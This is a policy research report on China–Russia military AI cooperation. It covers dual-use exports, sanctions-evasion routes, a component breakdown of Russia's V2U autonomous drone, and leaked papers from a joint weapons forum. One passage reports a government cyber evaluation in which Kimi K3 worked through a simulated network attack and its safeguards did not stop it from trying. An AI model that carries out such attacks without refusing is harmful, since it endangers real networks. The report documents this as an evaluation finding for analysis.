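# China–Russia cooperation on military AI and the limits of trust between them

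## What binds China and Russia, and what is there to share in military AI?

China and Russia are close military partners but not allies. Neither has promised to defend the other against attack, though Russia and North Korea exchanged such a promise in a June 2024 treaty. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Chinese companies have kept Russian arms factories supplied with parts and machinery, and both governments now speak of working more closely on artificial intelligence. Part of that work concerns military AI, meaning software that learns from data and that armed forces use, such as target recognition on drones, planning aids and cyber tools.

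On 4 February 2022, almost three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin visited Xi Jinping in Beijing and the two leaders declared a partnership with "no limits", the phrase most often used to describe it. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, their joint statement dismissed American advocacy of democracy and human rights as a way of gaining political influence, condemned economic sanctions of any kind, and pledged joint work against the Western liberal order. These shared complaints and intentions did not oblige either country to fight for the other.

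Rivalry with the United States is the main bond between China and Russia. In July 2025 China's foreign minister reportedly told the European Union's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States would then be free to focus fully on China. The *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026), by staff of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, relays the remark and describes the relationship as "strategic alignment rather than mutual trust". Beijing has not recognised any of Russia's territorial gains since 2014. The two armed forces have exercised together at least 119 times since 2003, but CEPA regards the drills more as display than as preparation for fighting side by side, which the two forces have never done.

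### How the arms trade reversed

In the 1950s the Soviet Union equipped China's forces and helped build its arms industry. By 1960 the two governments had fallen out, and military aid virtually stopped until relations returned to normal in 1989. Few major arms producers would sell to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square that year, and Russia's factories needed foreign customers to survive the Soviet collapse. *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?*, a study by Hart, Lin and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that China bought more than 83 percent of its imported arms from Russia between 1990 and 2005. The purchases included about 270 Su-27 and Su-30 fighters, for roughly $10–11 billion.

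China learned from those purchases by assembling Russian aircraft from kits, building others under licence and copying some without permission, which Moscow still resents. As Chinese factories improved, orders fell, and China's arms imports in 2011–2025 were 49 percent lower than in the previous fifteen years. Until 2014, CEPA writes, Russian planners had shown little interest in Chinese technology because they expected Western firms to keep cooperating with them. The annexation of Crimea ended much of that cooperation, and the sanctions of 2022 reduced it much further.

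China now sends Russia mostly dual-use goods, which are civilian products, such as chips, engines and machine tools, that also serve weapons production. China supplied over 62 percent of the computer-controlled machine tools that Russia imported between 2023 and early 2024, according to Hart and colleagues. As of March 2025, CEPA knew of no case in which China had supplied complete heavy weapons in quantity to Russia's regular forces.

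One reason for the restraint is the threat of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. In October 2025 Chinese state-owned companies suspended purchases of Russian seaborne oil because they feared these sanctions. But buyers found workarounds, and China's crude imports from Russia ended the year only about 8 percent down.

Russia's dependence on China ought to give Beijing bargaining power over Russian military secrets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that it already does, citing the Su-35 fighter and the S-400 air defence system as technology that Moscow is now willing to share. These examples are weak evidence, because CEPA dates the Su-35 deliveries to 2016 and 2017 and the S-400 purchase to 2018, years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Reports of joint work on a new missile defence system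 and a new submarine would support the argument better, if they are accurate.

### Where the two countries stand in AI

China is second only to the United States in AI, and Russia is far behind both. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable in the world at the time. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, the leading frontier model has always been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. For cyber skills alone, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, taking the Chinese model GLM-5.3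 as the best open-weight model.

Some dispute that Chinese AI still trails American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI in July 2026, had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website or program that users see. That skill is narrow and some way from military use. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

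A model that lags by some months can still do harm. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, though their simulated network had no active defenders.

Anyone can also download Kimi K3. It is an open-weight model, which means that its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. Whoever has the file can run, copy and modify the model. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some of their models.

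Chinese developers lack compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and American export controls deny them the best ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had five percent of US compute and was two years behind as a result. Zhang, citing the minutes of an investor meeting in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports instead that DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. The accounts differ on whether the figure describes China or only DeepSeek, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. The five percent is therefore a rough indication at best, but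 the shortage itself is not in doubt. It also affects how willing China is to share, because any chip it sets aside to run models for a partner is unavailable to its own developers.

Russia does not compete at this level. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) describes GigaChat and similar projects as niche products for the home market, above all for the state sector. Kiselev blames sanctions, the emigration of specialists and, more deeply, a political system in which no private owner is secure. Low research spending also plays a part. In 2023, Russia spent about 0.94 percent of its GDP on research and development, while China spent about 2.6 percent of a much larger GDP. Russia is also short of AI chips, so it has to adapt foreign models for anything near the frontier.

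Russia has the experience of a long war fought largely with drones, against an army that uses Western weapons. China has not fought a war for more than four decades. Trading Chinese electronics and software for Russian combat experience would therefore suit both sides.

### Five kinds of transfer

Such a trade could take five forms: components, finished systems, battlefield data and know-how, hosted access to a model, and model weights. Some are much easier to take back than others, which should matter to a government that does not fully trust its partner.

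Components are the most familiar case. The important ones in an AI-guided drone are the AI module, a small computer that runs image recognition, and the carrier board, a circuit board that connects the module to the drone's other parts. A supplier cannot take back modules it has already delivered, but it can refuse to ship more. Russia's navy was hurt by this kind of cutoff after 2014, when German, Finnish and Ukrainian ship engines became unavailable and shipyards had to delay or redesign several classes of vessel. The first five Buyan-M corvettes had German engines. For the other four, Russia turned to Chinese-made engines, which fell badly short in power and fuel consumption, according to CEPA. But ship engines are large and few firms make them. Small electronics are much easier to reroute through traders in Hong Kong, Kazakhstan or Turkey, so Beijing could cut them off only to the extent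 that it could police its own exporters.

The seller of a finished system hands it over but still controls the spare parts, ammunition and upgrades. The most relevant weapons here are loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and then destroy themselves by striking a target, and swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another as well as with their operators. Upgrades probably matter more for these weapons than for a tank, because enemies change their camouflage and jamming, and recognition software becomes less accurate unless it is retrained. A capable buyer may avoid depending on the seller by copying what it has bought. China developed its J-11 fighter from the Su-27 and its HQ-9 air defence missile from the S-300.

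A country that shares military know-how cannot take it back. In the 1950s, Soviet specialists trained Chinese nuclear scientists and helped with uranium enrichment and warhead design. Moscow ended virtually all military aid by 1960, but China drew on what it had already received and tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Battlefield data can also be kept indefinitely. Drone footage of real vehicles under real camouflage, or a log of which jamming worked against which radio link, is useful for training recognition software. The giver can only stop sending more, but that still gives it leverage because the war changes quickly and last year's footage loses value.

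Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its owner keeps the weights. It is the easiest of the five to withdraw, because the owner only has to close an account. It is also uncomfortable for military users, whose questions and documents pass through someone else's computers. Cheung and Wang recount that Chinese legal scholars object to foreign models because data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the provider may end the service at any moment. Russia's general staff could raise the same objections to a model hosted in China.

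By contrast, once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them or see where they have gone. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July 2026, and a Russian laboratory could download them as freely as anyone else, without a favour from Beijing. Russia would need a favour only to get unpublished weights through a private transfer. Such a transfer could involve ByteDance's Doubao models, which are closed, or Qwen 3 Max, which Alibaba has held back. It would be just as hard to undo as publication, and the recipient could pass on a copy.

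An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. Zhipu publishes its own weights and has an interest in making this argument. The British and American tests also suggest that even one running copy could break into a weak network. A country wary of sharing weights can perhaps take more reassurance from the fact that they do not improve by themselves. If it withholds the next version, it keeps some influence over a partner that cannot train its own models.

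### What the evidence can show

Reliable public information about this exchange is scarce, as CEPA acknowledges about the two countries' current military-technical cooperation as a whole. Most of the available information comes from leaks, wreckage, customs records, official statements and intelligence assessments. A weapon may be proposed, under contract or fielded, and evidence that it reached one stage does not prove that it reached the next.

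Leaked documents are good evidence of intentions. The news outlet The Insider obtained presentations from a Chinese-Russian military forum in Guangzhou in which the Chinese side proposed jointly developing loitering munition swarms. If genuine, the presentations show what someone wanted to build and in what detail, but not whether anybody paid for it. Leaks also get distorted when retold, as the two versions of Liang's remarks show.

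Wreckage is the best evidence that Russia uses Chinese parts in the war. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U, a drone that uses AI, and reported finding Chinese minicomputers, satellite navigation modules, motors, batteries and storage drives. A part found in a downed drone certainly reached the front, but its presence there doesn't establish who sold it or whether the maker or the Chinese government knew where it was going. As a party to the war, Ukraine also gains from exposing Russia's suppliers.

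Customs records show volumes and trends over years, which wreckage cannot. But they rarely show the final user, and false labels and shipping through third countries make them less reliable still. For example, Chinese companies have shipped drone engines labelled as "industrial refrigeration units" to a sanctioned Russian weapons maker.

Official statements are evidence of what a government wants others to believe. Before a naval exercise in February 2026, Iranian announcements suggested that Chinese forces would join the Iranian and Russian navies. Chinese official sources then described an exercise between Iran and Russia only. The statements alone are not enough to tell whether China stayed away or took part but chose not to mention it.

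Intelligence assessments can cover things that other sources miss, such as secret orders and private meetings, but outsiders cannot check the underlying evidence. The claim that China sent military observers into occupied Ukraine rests on intelligence reports that the Commission labels unconfirmed. The Commission's fact sheet also draws its passage on the V2U from the Ukrainian teardown and its passage on swarms from The Insider's leak, so it does not independently confirm either source.

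CEPA partly makes up for the scarce evidence by drawing conclusions from what hasn't been seen. If China had sent many tanks, someone would have photographed them. This inference is sound for tanks and fairly good for drones, but much weaker for model weights, because a copied file doesn't go through customs or leave wreckage.

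## What have China's dual-use exports given Russia's AI-guided weapons since 2022?

Chinese companies make most of the hardware in Russia's best-documented AI-guided drone, including its motor, batteries and storage drive. The module that runs its AI is American, but Russia now gets Western chips mainly through China and Hong Kong. It is easier to measure this trade than to tell how much of it reflects a decision by the Chinese government.

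### How much Russia buys from China

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom bar their companies from selling Russia 50 types of goods that it needs for its weapons. Their shared list of these goods, the Common High Priority List, begins with integrated circuits and also covers radio and navigation parts, cameras, bearings, optics, equipment for making electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

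The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates Russia's imports of these goods every quarter. Russia stopped publishing product-level trade data in 2022, so *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up the sales to Russia that other countries reported. These countries supply 97–98 percent of all Russian imports. But the United Arab Emirates, the source of about 5 percent of the listed goods in 2023, does not report such data, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in early 2024. Sellers who fear sanctions also have reason to hide their trade, so Risinger and colleagues expected their total to be too low.

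Risinger and Hilgenstock used this method in the July issue of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) and found that China's share of the listed goods had risen from about 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent now. In October, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume of military-use* (2026) added records of individual import transactions and put China's share at 50–70 percent, depending on the month. This figure is probably lower mainly because KSE counts Hong Kong separately. Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia have fallen by more than half since the invasion, but the transaction records suggest that the real amount roughly doubled. The lower figure for mainland China therefore doesn't mean that Russia depends less on mainland China and Hong Kong together.

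The transaction records also cast doubt on the earlier finding, based on official statistics, that Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for long periods. With the unrecorded trade included, imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level, before declining in 2024. Microelectronics is the only category in which estimated volumes have consistently exceeded their pre-war level. It also accounts for almost all of the $6–7 billion of Chinese trade that KSE thinks is missing from the official data, and it includes the processors and memory that AI-guided weapons need most.

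Bloomberg gives a higher figure for China's share of Russia's sanctioned technology imports, 90 percent. It cited unnamed people familiar with official statistics, who put the share at roughly 80 percent a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026). Kyiv Post's *China Becomes Main Gateway for Russia’s Sanctioned Tech Imports* notes that they gave no detailed breakdown by technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also uses the 90 percent figure, but it took the number from Bloomberg, so it is not a second estimate. Part of the rise came from tougher EU action against Russia's other supply routes, because closing those routes raises China's share even if China ships no more than before.

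Machine tools are the only category on the list whose recorded imports have risen since the controls began. Before the invasion, Russia bought most of them from Western and allied countries. It now has almost no alternative to China, and in 2025 it paid about four times as much for them as China's other customers did. The mark-up for the list as a whole was similar. These comparisons are rough, because one customs category can include both cheap and expensive machines. But a study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), found that prices of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 percent. Trade totals in dollars therefore exaggerate how much more Russia is getting.

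### Chinese-made or resold?

Trade statistics record where a shipment came from, not who made the goods, though some product categories give a hint. China replaced nearly all Western deliveries of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, and accounted for 95 percent of reported converter exports to Russia in 2025. Hong Kong took over from the Western suppliers of processors and controllers, but Risinger and Hilgenstock think most of these chips could still be Western products arriving by a new route.

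In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) used Ukrainian military intelligence's database of foreign parts in Russian weapons to identify 705 AI-relevant parts from recovered drones: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Chinese companies made fewer than 9 percent of these parts. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors.

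This is consistent with the trade figures, because China can supply most of the chips Russia buys while making few of them. Bondar describes China as the main channel through which Western microelectronics still reach Russia.

Bondar's count classifies parts by where their maker is headquartered, so an American company's chip counts as American even if an Asian factory produced it. The sample includes every processor that could in theory support AI, though many may have done simpler jobs. It also covers only parts that Ukrainians recovered and catalogued, which may not match what Russia buys. Still, the American lead is too large for these problems to explain.

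Resale extends to machine tools. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* followed four years of machine-tool exhibitions in Moscow and found that sanctioned Chinese suppliers were still bringing Western technology to Russia's defence industry.

### From the maker to the weapons plant

An American chip that ends up in Russia can first be sold legally. The maker sells it to a distributor, which sells it to an electronics trader in mainland China or Hong Kong. Both places buy so many Western parts for ordinary business that the small fraction bound for Russia is not noticeable in the totals.

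The trader then resells the chip to a Russian importer, directly or through a shell company or a third country such as Kazakhstan. American export controls still cover the chip abroad, so they apply to this sale even if no American takes part. Someone may also misdescribe the chip on the customs form. The importer then delivers it to the weapons plant, whose name need not appear on any foreign invoice.

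Chinese-made parts can reach Russia by a shorter route because China does not observe the Western controls. A Chinese factory can sell a motor straight to a Russian buyer, and its main risk is being put on a Western sanctions list. According to UNITED24 Media, the companies Ukrainian intelligence has named in connection with the V2U drone include Khimevraziya in Russia, and Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology in China.

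*A Marriage of Convenience* (Maggard, 2026) describes how Russian companies, besides buying parts, turn to Chinese partners for manufacturing skills and intellectual property that the Russian arms industry needs for the war.

### What slows the trade

Payment is a weak point in this chain. In December 2023 the US government authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's arms industry. Big Chinese banks have a lot to lose if they can't deal in dollars, so small regional banks, which the Commission describes as cut off from the dollar system, make payments for sanctioned Russian buyers. Intermediaries help disguise these payments. Russian importers also need yuan. After Washington sanctioned the Moscow exchange in June 2024, the yuan's share of foreign currency trading there jumped to 99.8 percent, and reports of yuan shortages in Russia followed.

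India's trade with Russia shows how much the threat of secondary sanctions can achieve. In 2023 Russia imported roughly $1–10 million a month from India in one category of listed goods, which includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. By August 2024 monthly imports had reached $137 million. Risinger and colleagues recount that a senior US Treasury official had reportedly sent Indian banks a thinly veiled warning in July, and that by September imports had fallen to $7 million.

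Chinese supplies did not collapse like this. China's mark-up for Russian buyers also did not rise immediately after the December 2023 order, as it might have if the order had suddenly made the trade much harder. The trade continues even though the US Treasury has sanctioned nearly 300 individuals and companies from China and Hong Kong. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese companies feared the fallout from Western sanctions and showed little sign of expanding their supply chains inside Russia.

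Since September 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce has required export licences for certain drones and for parts such as some engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. A year later it also barred the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows to be for military use. These rules formally apply to Russian and Ukrainian buyers alike, but their effect depends heavily on what the seller declares. If a trader names a civilian customer in Hong Kong or Kazakhstan, a customs officer has little reason to object. The drone engines shipped to Russia as "industrial refrigeration units" suggest that some sellers feel a need to hide what they export, though perhaps more from Western sanctions officials than from Chinese customs.

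Beijing can be much stricter when it chooses. On 24 July 2026 the same ministry banned the supply of dual-use goods to 14 named European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and a Polish university. *China hits Europe’s defence industry in response to the EU’s 21st sanctions* (Uznańska, 2026) presents the ban as an answer to new EU sanctions over Russia's war. The ban shows that the ministry has the legal means to forbid Chinese companies to supply a named foreign weapons maker, though it may be as hard to enforce as the Western lists.

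### Inside the V2U

The V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Cadets displayed it at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, and Russia first used it in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By May 2025 Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio and drone specialist who works closely with the armed forces and has inspected recovered V2Us.

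On 9 June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of the parts in Russia's V2U drone. Hubina (2025) quotes the agency's statement in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* adds details from Beskrestnov. SMG Conferences identifies two more foreign components, the camera sensor and the Wi-Fi adapter.

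| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sony IMX477 image sensor | Captures the camera's pictures | Japan |
| Lidar | Measures distance to the ground with a laser | China |
| 128-gigabyte storage drive | Probably holds terrain images | China |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin AI module | Runs the image recognition | United States |
| Leetop A203 or A603 carrier board | Connects the AI module to the other parts | China |
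| Satellite navigation module | Gives a position when signals get through | China |
| Microdrive modem and router | Links the drone to an operator over the mobile network | Russian brand, Chinese components |
| Intel wireless adapter | Provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | United States |
| Motor, batteries, servos and speed controllers | Power and steer the drone | China |
| TE Connectivity relay | Switches an electric circuit | Ireland |

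The drone has only one satellite navigation module, which Ukrainian intelligence took as a sign that its designers had stopped relying on signals that Ukraine can jam. The agency assumes that the computer works out the drone's position by matching live camera pictures to terrain images stored before take-off, which needs no outside signal. This method works less well where fighting has changed the landscape.

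The lidar points straight down. It could measure only the drone's height, or it could record a profile of the ground for the computer to compare with a stored one. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* leaves both possibilities open.

The AI module also searches the camera's images for targets. According to Bondar, it reportedly does this with YOLOv5, a neural network that finds objects in images. Anyone can download YOLOv5, so Russia didn't need China's help to get it, but the developers would still have had to train it on pictures of their intended targets.

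Ukrainian intelligence stated that the drone can search for and select targets by itself, but it may not select them well. Calibre Defence considers armoured vehicles and howitzers easy enough to recognise, because little else looks like them. Civilian cars are much harder, and both armies use them near the front. The software cannot identify whose car it is without another clue, such as soldiers getting in.

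Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. If the drones chose these targets themselves, their software either misclassified civilians as soldiers or treated any cluster of vehicles as a target.

It is unclear how the seven drones coordinated. Long War Journal suggests they could have used their mobile or Wi-Fi links. Beskrestnov thinks they recognised each other by the colours painted on their wings. Bondar considers this plausible and adds that such groups fly at staggered heights, which would keep each drone in view of the others. Ukrainian intelligence did not address the question in June. There is good evidence that the drones attack in groups, but the case for a true swarm rests mainly on one specialist's observations and on inference from painted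 wings.

Sources also disagree about the carrier board. Ukrainian intelligence identified it as the Leetop A203, while Long War Journal and Bondar identified it as the A603. They may have been describing different drones, or someone may have made a mistake. Either way, the board is from Leetop, a Chinese company, and the module on it is from Nvidia.

The V2U drone's Leetop unit is an American Nvidia AI module on a Chinese carrier board. The Ukrainian statement called the unit a Chinese minicomputer but named the Nvidia module in the same sentence. The Commission's later fact sheet says the V2U runs on "Chinese minicomputers" and leaves Nvidia out, so a reader could easily conclude that China supplied the drone's AI hardware. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the module's price as $249 and its intended users as developers and students,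 so it is not a rare military product.

### Russian drone autonomy by 2026

The V2U kept changing after the teardown. V2Us from June and July 2025 still had a modem, so an operator could steer them by video. Those that Ukraine recovered in October and November had no modem or any other way to communicate with the outside. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

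Because the drone has no modem, nobody can redirect it or call it off after launch, and Ukraine has no control signal to jam. The missing modem also makes it harder for Russia to learn from combat, since a drone that destroys itself without transmitting anything leaves no footage to train the AI on. Beskrestnov had assumed that Russia was using the early sorties for that training. The lack of a modem doesn't show how well the drone picks its targets.

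Jetson modules have also turned up in other Russian drones. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in Ukrainian intelligence's parts database, documents a Jetson Orin Nano developer kit in a Russian-built version of Iran's long-range attack drone. Bondar also lists a Jetson TX2 from a ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone. Such a module makes onboard image recognition possible, but its presence alone does not prove that a drone chose its own targets.

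Most Russian AI guidance is much simpler than the V2U's. The Molniya, for example, is a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood. It began as a volunteer project, and its first version reportedly cost around $300. The operator selects a target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then tracks the object's contrast and movement, so the drone can finish its dive even if jamming cuts the link. The software does not identify whether the object is a tank or a tractor. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version has this tracking feature.

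In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones but only about 400 Lancets, a loitering munition that costs around $50,000. One Lancet operator has described an AI function that takes over in the final approach. But when Ukrainian specialists watched footage of a strike on a fast naval drone that the Lancet's maker had publicised, they thought a human had steered the Lancet to the end.

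Russia has made the least progress on its most ambitious plans, such as drone swarms. The drone maker Kronshtadt has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which a large unmanned aircraft would command up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that any of these swarms had reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

China's contribution to this kind of autonomy is therefore mostly indirect. Chinese motors, batteries and machine tools help Russia build drones in large numbers. Chinese and Hong Kong traders help it obtain the Western processors that a smaller number of those drones use to recognise objects.

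### Tolerance or policy?

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was not directly a party to the war in Ukraine, did not have the final say on a settlement and was pressing for peace talks. But Western officials cited in *China expanding aid for Russia’s war, Western officials say* (Wickham, Nardelli and Murphy, 2026) called China the key facilitator of the war and said that Russia could not continue it without Chinese dual-use components and minerals. The US ambassador to NATO went further and claimed that China could end the war with a call to Putin.

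Wang's position does not really answer the officials, because a country can stay out of a war and still supply one side's factories. The officials spoke anonymously and published no evidence, but the trade figures support them on Russia's dependence. There is much less evidence for the ambassador's claim. Losing Chinese parts would badly damage Russian drone production, but that does not mean Putin would give up the war if Xi asked.

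The V2U is weak evidence that Beijing has decided to share military AI. Its AI module is an American product sold to developers for a few hundred dollars, its recognition software is reportedly a free download, and its Chinese parts are ordinary commercial goods. If the Chinese state had set out to give Russia an autonomous weapon, one might expect a Chinese AI processor, recognition software from a Chinese military laboratory, or training images from the Chinese armed forces. Published descriptions of the V2U mention none of these. The high prices also suggest that Chinese sellers are profiting from a customer with few alternatives, rather than that Beijing is running an aid programme.

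Others see the scale of the trade as proof of government policy. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, call the alignment between the two governments deliberate and note that the economic relationship has deepened every year. Western governments have published the names of hundreds of Chinese suppliers, so Beijing almost certainly knows about them. China would lose little trade by stopping them, since Russia buys only about 3 percent of its goods exports. Udinmwen (2026), in *China says it didn't start the war and will not be part*, reported that one supplier, a Chinese state-owned company, had shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre, enough for about 1,300 attack drones, to a sanctioned Russian plant.

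This argument is strong as far as the trade itself is concerned. Beijing has chosen to let sales to Russian arms makers go on for more than four years, though it banned sales to named European ones within days of a dispute. Some shipments would get through whatever it did, but it could make the trade far riskier for Chinese companies than it has.

Letting companies sell motors and resell American chips is still a much smaller commitment than handing over Chinese military software. Beijing can deny responsibility for a trader in Shenzhen, and the trader's goods reveal nothing about China's own weapons. Maggard finds that China appears to have limited its cooperation on advanced conventional weapons where that cooperation did not serve its own technological ambitions. The dual-use trade seldom calls for such caution, because most of what Russia buys is on sale to anyone.

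## What weapons are the two countries developing together?

China and Russia have never publicly shown an AI weapon that they developed together. Leaked papers describe serious preparation for one joint weapon, an air and missile defence system. They also describe a Chinese proposal for swarms of loitering munitions that would rely heavily on AI. The weapons that already exist, such as Russia's Garpiya attack drone and China's Feilong-60A munition, each belong to one country, which had help from the other.

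### What the two governments admit

On 1 February 2024, officials from several Russian and Chinese government bodies met in Beijing for consultations on the military use of AI, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024). The officials compared their doctrines and assessments of the technology, and found their approaches similar. They focused mainly on the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

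The South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’* pointed out that Beijing, by contrast, announced consultations on "outer space security, biosecurity and artificial intelligence" without mentioning any military use of AI. China has a motive for the omission, since it presents itself as neutral in the Ukraine war. But it may simply have covered several meetings in one short statement, since Interfax's *Moscow, Beijing discuss space, biological security* reported that the two sides held separate talks on space security in Beijing on the same day.

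The two countries held further consultations on military AI in Moscow on 20 November 2025. According to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*, Konstantin Vorontsov led the Russian side and Li Chijiang the Chinese side. Both are deputy heads of their foreign ministries' arms control departments and their job is to negotiate rules for weapons, so these meetings are poor evidence of joint weapons work.

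China and Russia's conduct in UN talks on military AI is better evidence of a shared diplomatic position than of joint weapons development. The talks take place in Geneva in a group of government experts that decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Russia wants this group to remain the main forum for military AI after its current mandate ends in 2026. Other countries have started to look elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how the discussion spread during 2025 from Geneva to New York, where the General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. Neither China nor Russia has joined an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 46 countries had endorsed by early 2024.

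The two governments disagree, however, about a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which China has repeatedly supported and Russia has not. In February 2025, the month Russia first used the V2U in combat, the Russian Federation (2025) argued in a statement to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that no working models of such weapons existed. Russia also objected to making "responsible use" the only basis for future rules. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, is more comfortable with that phrase. In a June 2026 speech summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he stressed the importance of responsible military use and called the spread of AI in armed forces irreversible.

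China's ban would also cover less than it seems to. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that nobody can recall but that does not learn in flight would probably remain legal. China can therefore support this ban without giving up the weapons that it or Russia is most likely to build.

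### The leaked forum papers

Most of what outsiders know about joint weapons projects comes from five documents that The Insider, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* reported on in July 2026. According to The Insider's *Shooting Starlink*, they are four slide presentations from a secret Chinese-Russian forum and a ten-page protocol that negotiators signed in Moscow on 5 June 2023. An anonymous source had first passed papers to *Der Spiegel* more than a year before the reports appeared.

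The forum on military-technical cooperation has met roughly once a year since 2020. The third meeting took place in Guangzhou in November 2023. At the fourth, in Yekaterinburg in December 2024, about 80 delegates had to hand back even their programme brochures. A sixth is due in St Petersburg at the end of 2026. The two governments discuss some of the same subjects more openly elsewhere. The day after the Yekaterinburg forum opened, their diplomats discussed missile defence in Beijing, and TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on missile aspects of strategic stability* (2024) reported the meeting.

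Chinese specialists gave all four presentations. Two researchers from China's main state space contractor proposed a joint campaign against Starlink, the satellite internet network that Ukrainian forces depend on. It would begin with legal and diplomatic pressure, continue with jamming and competition for radio frequencies, and end with malware and cheap weapons that destroy satellites. Chen Wang, from a Chinese military vehicle institute, proposed a joint armoured vehicle with an uncrewed turret, its own drone swarm and an AI-driven active protection system, which stops incoming missiles before they hit. Yu Wu, from the state aircraft maker AVIC, offered joint laboratories and shared intellectual property in aviation. The fourth presentation, on loitering munitions, is the most important for military AI.

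The Moscow protocol is stronger evidence than the slides because both sides signed it. It followed nine days of talks in which a Chinese delegation and Almaz-Antey, Russia's leading air defence manufacturer, discussed a joint system for shooting down ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

In June 2023, the two sides agreed on what to develop and on a schedule for negotiating, but they had not agreed a contract. The protocol required Russia to send a draft contract by August, with talks to follow in the last quarter of the year. This timetable conflicts with The Insider's claim, repeated in Meduza's *Russia and China discussed plans to destroy Starlink satellites*, that the Chinese delegation left Moscow with an arms contract.

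The journalists checked the protocol against flight records. Nine of the 16 Chinese officials on its delegation list flew from Beijing to Moscow on 28 May 2023 under a single reservation, and their names on the ticket matched the list exactly. A tenth took the same flight on a separate booking. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the protocol is authentic, because hackers have leaked Russian flight bookings from 2023, and a skilled forger could have built a delegation list from them.

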